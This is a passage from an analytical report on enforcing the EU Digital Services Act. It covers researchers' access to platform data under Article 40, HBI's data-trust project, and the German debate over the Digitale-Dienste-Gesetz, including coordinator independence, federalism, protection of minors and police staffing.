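The team applies through an EU portal, either to the Irish coordinator directly or to the German one, which makes an initial assessment and passes the file on. The Irish coordinator decides in both cases, because Meta is established in Ireland. It has 80 working days to send Meta a "reasoned request" or tell the researchers why it will not, though it can extend the deadline if it explains the delay.

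The reasoned request also sets the conditions of access. Meta might transfer the data to the researchers, or the researchers might have to analyse it in a secure environment run by Meta or a third party. The secure environment seems more likely for individual viewing histories. Platforms can suggest conditions, but the delegated act, which contains the Commission's detailed rules for this procedure, does not require the coordinator to accept them.

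Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger the security of its service or its trade secrets. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse. Meta can also propose mediation, but the coordinator can decline it and makes the final decision on the changes.

If all this works, the researchers could count the German accounts that received the claim, how often each received it, and how many views came from recommendations. That would answer the question about exposure and allow a much better test of the WIK authors' argument, but it would not show whether anyone changed their vote. Linking platform data to surveys of consenting users, as Seiling and colleagues suggest, would help. They also think the delegated act leaves room for test environments in which researchers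 could run experiments, but access to one is not guaranteed.

### Access since October 2025

Researchers had already obtained some public data from X, TikTok and Meta before the second route opened, though they often complained about its quality. The Commission has put some pressure on platforms. AliExpress made binding commitments on public data in June 2025, and in October the Commission provisionally found TikTok and Meta in breach of their obligations. In December it fined X, partly for failing to give researchers access.

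Researchers gained a route to non-public data on 29 October 2025, when the delegated act came into force, but the first months were disappointing. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, which the team submitted through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October, as soon as the portal was available. The Irish coordinator rejected it on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on data access that discussed the procedure in detail, so many less experienced applicants will probably also fail most of the criteria.

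The timing may explain some of this. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish coordinator's guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the rejection, so later applicants at least know what the coordinator expects.

The law firm Matheson stated in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an undated note written after the guidance came out, that the Irish coordinator had not yet used its power to request data for vetted researchers. On 19 May 2026, the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Almost seven months after the route opened, they were still preparing for the step that requires a platform to respond.

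A lack of demand is unlikely to be the problem. The Irish coordinator surveyed 116 researchers in 2025, and 103 of them planned to apply within the first year. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next* puts their planned submissions at 602, or almost 12 a week. Some of these won't be sent, but even a fraction would be a lot of work for the Irish coordinator, which decides on applications for data from most of the large platforms.

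Money is another difficulty. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a circle in which researchers need data to win grants, and grants to afford the long application for data. They also met platform representatives who would rather test researchers' hypotheses themselves than hand over data. Researchers have good reason to resist this, as an independent study found that earlier research with Meta made its platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are, because the published work did not mention temporary changes to the algorithm around the 2020 US election. The Nyhan experiment came from the same collaboration, so its result also deserves some caution.

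### HBI's own data infrastructure

HBI has worked on the more modest problem of how researchers can share data they have already collected. Leibniz-HBI's *Data Portal Right-Wing Extremism* describes a project with GESIS, the Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences, that ran from 2022 to 2025. Researchers who study racism and right-wing extremism often compile lists of relevant social media accounts. These lists take a lot of work to make, and sharing them is sensitive because they link identifiable people to extremist politics.

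The partners therefore developed a "data trust", an intermediary between those who collect the lists and those who want to use them. GESIS houses the trust office, while HBI built the technical exchange and prepared templates for the legal documents. In this model, the research community sets the rules for who may see which data. From November 2023, the partners worked on involving more researchers in these decisions and on automatically checking whether lists were still current.

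A data trust can save several teams from compiling the same list of accounts, though it cannot make a platform release anything. A good list would help with an Article 40 application, because researchers could name the accounts they want to study. HBI has also run a Social Media Observatory, which collects public social media data and shares tools and methods with other researchers. Collecting this data becomes harder when platforms restrict their interfaces.

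Kettemann's chapter with Leerssen and Heldt, *Scraping By?* (2023), discusses European rules on researchers' access to social media and was published before the delegated act. Seiling and colleagues cite it when they say that the legal status of scraping (automatically collecting data from a website's public pages) is unclear. That status still matters now that Article 40 applies, because researchers have used scraping to find errors in the data platforms gave them.

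## Enforcing the Digital Services Act in Germany

The DSA leaves much of the organisation of the national coordinators to the member states, which raised a constitutional problem in Germany. The DSA requires a coordinator that no minister can direct, but under German law, ministers are supposed to direct authorities, and the 16 states are responsible for media regulation.

### Independence and federalism

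Article 50 requires coordinators to be completely independent. No ministry may overrule a coordinator's decisions on the DSA, review their legality or discipline its staff over them. This fits badly with the usual German view of democratic legitimacy, in which parliament holds a minister responsible for an authority's work and the minister can therefore give the authority instructions.

In *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog zur öffentlichen Anhörung am Mittwoch, den 21. Februar 2024*, the Mannheim law professor Müller-Terpitz (2024) told the Bundestag that the courts allow some authorities to be independent. The EU's Court of Justice accepts this if a legislature can change the law governing the authority and judges can review its actions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has called independent authorities "precarious", but accepts them when there is a specific reason, such as protection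 from political interference or industry pressure. Müller-Terpitz sees the DSA's subject as a further reason, because open public debate needs regulators who keep their distance from the state.

Federalism makes it harder to decide who should enforce the DSA. When Germany transfers a power to the EU, the division of powers within Germany stays the same, so the federation does not gain control of media law when the EU legislates on platforms. The constitution also largely separates federal from state administration. The Constitutional Court therefore restricts "mixed administration", in which both levels plan or decide together and it becomes unclear who is responsible. Giving the whole DSA to a federal authority might take powers from the states, and requiring both levels to decide jointly might also be unconstitutional.

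### HBI's response to the first draft

The federal digital ministry presented its first draft of the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz (DDG) on 1 August 2023. In *Zum DDG-Referentenentwurf des BMDV vom 1. August 2023*, Mast, Kettemann and colleagues (2023) had few concerns about federalism. They argued that the EU has no general power over media law, so the DSA cannot have media regulation as its main purpose. Its recitals let member states impose further duties on online services for other legitimate public interests, and the aims of German media law probably qualify.

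They also doubted that the DDG would exclude the states from supervision through the rule that federal law overrides state law. The rule applies only when two laws cover the same facts and lead to incompatible results. A federal authority and a state authority can supervise the same company under different laws without such a conflict.

For Mast and colleagues, the question of mixed administration depends on who makes the final decision. The draft let the state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and online media, supply information and take part in proceedings that touched on media law. Mast and colleagues held that responsibility lies with the authority that has the legal power to determine the content of a decision, even if it consults another authority. The Constitutional Court's leading case concerned much closer cooperation, in which joint federal and local bodies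 administered benefits for jobseekers and could issue binding decisions themselves. Their view seems right, since otherwise almost any cooperation between federal and state authorities would be suspect.

The four lawyers were more concerned about the draft's limits on legal challenges. To speed up enforcement, the draft abolished the internal objection procedure and the right to appeal against a first court ruling. But an independent coordinator is already free from most ministerial and parliamentary control, so the courts are the main check on it. Mast and colleagues accepted another measure meant to speed up enforcement, which requires companies to obey an order while they challenge it.

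Mast and colleagues also objected to the draft giving the Federal Agency for the Protection of Children and Young People in the Media (BzKJ) sole responsibility for enforcing Article 28(1), which requires platforms to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The federation claims power over a platform's structures and the states claim power over content, but a platform cannot build a system against the grooming of children without first defining which messages count as grooming. Mast and colleagues thought that lawyers had never settled what "media" and "content" mean in this division of powers. Disinformation will make this problem worse because the concern is its effect on society rather than on one person's rights. They suggested that a federal-state working group should resolve the question with academic help.

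### The coordinator's head

The government's bill, which the Bundestag received in January 2024, set up the coordinator inside the Bundesnetzagentur. It gave special responsibilities to the BzKJ, bodies named by the states and the federal data protection commissioner. The digital committee invited experts to a hearing that February. *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger des Deutschen Bundestages zum Entwurf des Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes (DDG)* (Mast, 2024) summarises the opinion in 23 points, several of which only express approval of the bill.

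The 2023 draft required the coordinator's head to have relevant qualifications and professional experience, but the bill dropped this requirement. Mast wanted it restored, arguing that a smaller pool of candidates would make the post less political and that a head with expertise would be less likely to follow outside pressure uncritically. The law already requires expertise of the data protection commissioner. Müller-Terpitz considered the question a political choice and the smaller pool a disadvantage. Mast's view is more convincing for an office that depends on its independence, although a loosely worded requirement would not stop a minister set on a particular candidate.

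The bill also gave the coordinator a research budget, which the government put at €300,000 a year. Mast calculated that three postdoctoral researchers would use it up, so the budget could not make up for a head who did not know the field.

Both experts worried about the coordinator's place inside a larger authority. The Bundesnetzagentur answers to the economics ministry in its other work, such as energy and telecommunications. Under the bill, its president would run the coordinator until the government appointed a head, and would also propose candidates. Mast saw a risk that ministries would use their usual channels to influence DSA decisions, and that the president would have a reason to delay the nomination. Mast proposed letting the data protection commissioner, who does not answer to a ministry, run the coordinator in the meantime.

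Müller-Terpitz focused on the permanent arrangement, which looked like an authority within an authority. The bill did not make clear who would represent the inner authority in court or control its budget, and Müller-Terpitz proposed giving both powers to the coordinator. This would probably do more for the coordinator's independence than a different interim head, because the powers would still matter after the first appointment.

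Mast and Müller-Terpitz also disagreed about Germany's vote on the European Board for Digital Services. The bill let other German authorities take part in the Board's work but did not state who would vote. Mast wanted the law to reserve the vote for the coordinator. The Commission can start the DSA's crisis response only if the Board recommends it, and a dispute over who casts Germany's vote would be embarrassing in an emergency. Müller-Terpitz thought the coordinator's right to vote was clear enough and wanted the law to require its head to take the other authorities' views into account. The Bundestag could have adopted both proposals.

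Two of Mast's other proposals would have helped outsiders learn more about platforms. One would have restored a clause from the 2023 draft that extended German whistleblower protection to reports of DSA breaches. Mast cited Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook as an example of what ordinary complaints would miss. The other would have required the coordinator to inform the public about digital services, which the bill only allowed it to do.

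### The advisory board

The DSA does not require an advisory board, but the bill gave the German coordinator one, with members from research, civil society and business. Mast described it as an expert body with few powers. It could advise on general questions, but the coordinator's head did not have to follow its advice or keep it continuously informed about the office's work.

Mast wanted the board to influence the coordinator through publicity rather than binding recommendations, because a coordinator that had to obey the board would no longer be independent, even if the board itself were. The board would have rights to information, publish its recommendations and be able to criticise the coordinator openly. It would also advise the other authorities that enforce the DSA. The two ministries that approve the board's rules of procedure would check only whether the rules were lawful, so that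 they could not use their approval to slow down a critical board.

The boldest proposal was to let the board elect the coordinator's head, or at least nominate candidates. Some state media authorities already choose their directors similarly. The change would weaken the ministries' influence, but it could make the head depend on the board, especially when seeking a second term. Business associations would also help choose the person who regulates their members. Müller-Terpitz considered the board's purely advisory role appropriate, which seems the safer view, at least for the election.

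Mast also saw possible conflicts of interest among the board's members. In Mast's view, consumer and business associations on the board should not also be "trusted flaggers", whose reports of illegal content platforms must prioritise, because the coordinator awards that status. For the same reason, academics on the board should ideally not ask the coordinator for platform data under Article 40. That advice now applies to Mast, who has sat on the board since July 2024.

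### Who protects minors

By January 2024 the government's bill gave the states a share in enforcing Article 28, but it divided responsibilities in such a complicated way that Mast called the division a failure. The BzKJ would enforce "structural precautionary measures", except those under the states' own treaty on the protection of minors in the media (JMStV) in its version of 14 December 2021. State authorities would be responsible for the measures under the treaty.

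Before officials can ask whether Article 28 requires a video platform to introduce age checks, they have to work out whether the 2021 treaty would have required them and whether an age check is "structural". If the answer to both questions is yes, a state media authority is responsible. If the check is structural but the treaty would not have required it, the case goes to the BzKJ. Neither the DSA nor the treaty uses the term "structural precautionary measure". Article 28 has replaced the treaty's rules as the legal basis for such an order, so Mast called those rules "phantom norms" that now serve only to determine which office is in charge.

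The bill also left a gap because it made neither the BzKJ nor the states responsible for measures that were not structural in any sense. These would fall to the Bundesnetzagentur, which has no special expertise in protecting minors.

Mast did not object to the division itself. EU law lets a member state appoint several authorities if their tasks are clear and the coordinator keeps a central role. German constitutional law permits the division because each authority acts on its own responsibility, with its own staff and money. The BzKJ may have to hear the states' supervisory body before it issues an order, but it still decides alone. This argument, also made in the 2023 statement, refutes the charge of mixed administration but does not show that the division will work well.

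Müller-Terpitz saw a constitutional risk in the fixed reference to the 2021 treaty. The states were planning to require video platforms to have a system for reporting content harmful to minors. The states might then have the power to enforce that rule, but the DDG would not recognise that power because the rule was not in the 2021 version. Müller-Terpitz recommended deleting the date. Mast thought a reference to the current treaty might well be lawful but would not resolve the basic confusion.

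The states wanted a larger role in enforcement. The Bundestag asked experts, including a representative of the state media authorities, whether the bill involved the states sufficiently and constitutionally. In comments on the bill that the Bundestag published, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, had argued that enforcement by state authorities, the constitution's normal model for federal laws, would not undermine the DSA. It also opposed giving the data protection commissioner a role in the coordinator's enforcement, which it considered incompatible with independent data protection supervision. The Bundesrat was right that the authorities have to exchange information under any model, but platforms operate across all 16 states, and full state enforcement would have made a common approach harder.

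Mast proposed two ways for the law to divide responsibility between the BzKJ and the states. It could divide it by service, for example by making the states responsible for video platforms and the BzKJ for all other services. Or it could give the BzKJ a closed list of structural measures and leave everything else to the states. Mast preferred the list because it would make better use of the states' experience with content.

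Dreyer's commentary on Article 28, which Mast cites, points towards a division by service. Like other commentators, Dreyer reads "measures" broadly. The article probably requires all of a provider's measures together to achieve the necessary protection, without prescribing any single measure. If so, a division by measure is awkward, because the BzKJ might examine a platform's default settings and a state authority its content warnings without either judging the overall result. A division by service would let one authority assess the whole platform. Dreyer has since written *No Child's Play*, a book for general readers on the protection of minors. According to HBI, it covers the law, how young people use media and technological change.

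Before passing the DDG, the Bundestag gave the state authorities responsibility for individual measures under the treaty as well. This narrows the gap Mast found, but the "structural" test and the 2021 date remain. The BzKJ's workload has also grown, because its earlier rules on structural measures covered services with at least a million users in Germany, while Article 28 applies to every online platform except those run by small and very small companies.

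### Police posts and fines

Mast's sharpest criticism of the bill was about staffing. The bill planned 76.56 posts for the coordinator. It also planned to expand the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) unit that receives reports of online crime from fewer than 50 posts to 450, almost six times the coordinator's number. Mast warned that the coordinator might end up with fewer than planned.

The police unit needs staff because Article 18 requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The government expected 720,000 cases a year. Mast accepted that officers would sometimes have to act within hours and be available around the clock, but considered both the forecast and the number of planned positions exaggerated. The DSA also protects consumers, free expression and public debate, and Mast saw no reason in principle to rank these below security. Mast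 therefore argued that some of the planned police positions should go to the coordinator and the other authorities that impose fines.

Comparing totals does not show how many people each office needs, though the imbalance is striking. At the forecast 720,000 cases, each of the 450 posts would handle about 1,600 a year, or roughly seven per working day, which is not an absurdly light load. Mast's case therefore depends on the forecast being wrong, and the opinion offers no alternative estimate. The Bundestag did at least require the government to report each year, starting in June 2025, on the number and type of offences platforms notify to the BKA.

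International comparisons support the claim that the coordinator was small. Ireland's regulator had reportedly grown from 40 to 160 employees by November 2023, and the Commission planned 123 full-time posts for the DSA in 2024. Ireland supervises far more of the largest platforms, as Mast acknowledged, so Germany does not need to match it.

Mast also wanted the DDG to list the crimes that Article 18 covers and limit the list to serious offences against life and safety. The EU has not harmonised these offences, so a German list would not interfere with the DSA. Müller-Terpitz warned that the DSA's full harmonisation leaves Germany very little room to extend the reporting duty to other crimes, and the same objection may apply to narrowing it. Mast also expected foreign companies to ignore a German list and over-report to be safe, so the police would still have to filter the reports.

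The constitution requires laws that impose fines to be especially precise, so that people know what they must not do. Mast therefore approved of the bill's lack of fines for breaches of Article 18, which is vague. But Mast wanted fines for platforms that persistently break Article 14(4), which requires them to apply their terms diligently and with regard to users' fundamental rights.

Critics had warned that fines over individual pieces of content would overload the coordinator. Mast replied that the coordinator can choose which cases to pursue, and that its staffing should match its tasks rather than the reverse. The first reply is legally correct but not very reassuring, since an understaffed coordinator may use its discretion mainly to drop cases.

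### From the proposals to the law

The DDG came into force on 14 May 2024. The table follows five HBI proposals through the legislation.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the objection procedure and appeals (Mast and colleagues) | Adopted. The January 2024 bill no longer abolished them. |
| Do not leave Article 28(1) to the BzKJ alone (Mast and colleagues) | Adopted. State authorities enforce part of it. |
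| Replace the "structural" test for dividing Article 28(1) (Mast) | Not adopted. The Bundestag only added individual measures to the states' share. |
| Repeal the rest of the older Network Enforcement Act, the NetzDG (Mast) | Not adopted. Its rule on a German address for legal documents survives for networks based outside the EU. |
| Change the law's name (Mast) | Not adopted. |

On these points, at least, the lawyers had more success before the bill reached parliament than afterwards. Other critics may have raised the same objections, so the table does not show that HBI caused the changes.

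Mast also had a smaller but reasonable concern about the name of the German law, "Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz". It is almost identical to the DSA's official German title, "Gesetz über digitale Dienste", and Mast compared the pair to the rival Judean fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. EU law forbids national laws that hide the fact that an EU regulation applies directly. The English summary on the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes* page illustrates the problem by translating both names as "Digital Services Act".

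### The states' next treaty

Germany's states are reforming their own media law in two parts, called the Digital Media State Treaty. The first part concerns, among other things, the state media authorities' powers under EU rules on media, political advertising and AI. The states' heads of government considered the draft on 25 June 2026, according to the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). The Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) told the city's parliament in August that Berlin intended to conclude it.

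The second part brings the states closer to what the DSA regulates. In *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025), a resolution of the Rundfunkkommission, the body in which the states coordinate media policy, the states claim to have set international standards for regulating platforms as early as 2020. The Rundfunkkommission's *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025) presents options for further discussion on protecting the conditions for communication in a free democracy. According to IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal news service, the plans also touch on competition law, cooperation between media companies and the power of platforms.

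Schulz, Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Kettemann and Mast have written an expert opinion on this second part, which would change both the State Media Treaty and the treaty on minors. Any such reform must overcome two obstacles in EU law.

One limit on state rules is the DSA's full harmonisation. According to the 2023 statement, the states can still regulate a good deal, provided that they pursue an aim other than the DSA's. In a 2024 opinion, Mast concluded that the DSA displaces the NetzDG's rule on a German address for legal documents, because the rule serves much the same purpose as the contact points and legal representatives that the DSA requires, but is stricter. By the same reasoning, a state rule to protect the diversity of opinion has a fair chance of being compatible with the DSA, while a stricter version of Article 28 for minors does not.

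The other obstacle is the country-of-origin principle in the EU's E-Commerce Directive, under which an online service is mainly subject to the law of the member state where it is established. In November 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on providers based elsewhere in the EU. Busch and Oster argued in a 2026 opinion for die medienanstalten, the association of the state media authorities, that measures to ensure media pluralism fall outside this principle. For the protection of minors, they think the states may pass general rules that bind a provider only once a state authority issues a specific order against it. This may satisfy the Court, but the authorities would have to act against one company at a time, and most of the largest platforms are based in Ireland or the Netherlands.
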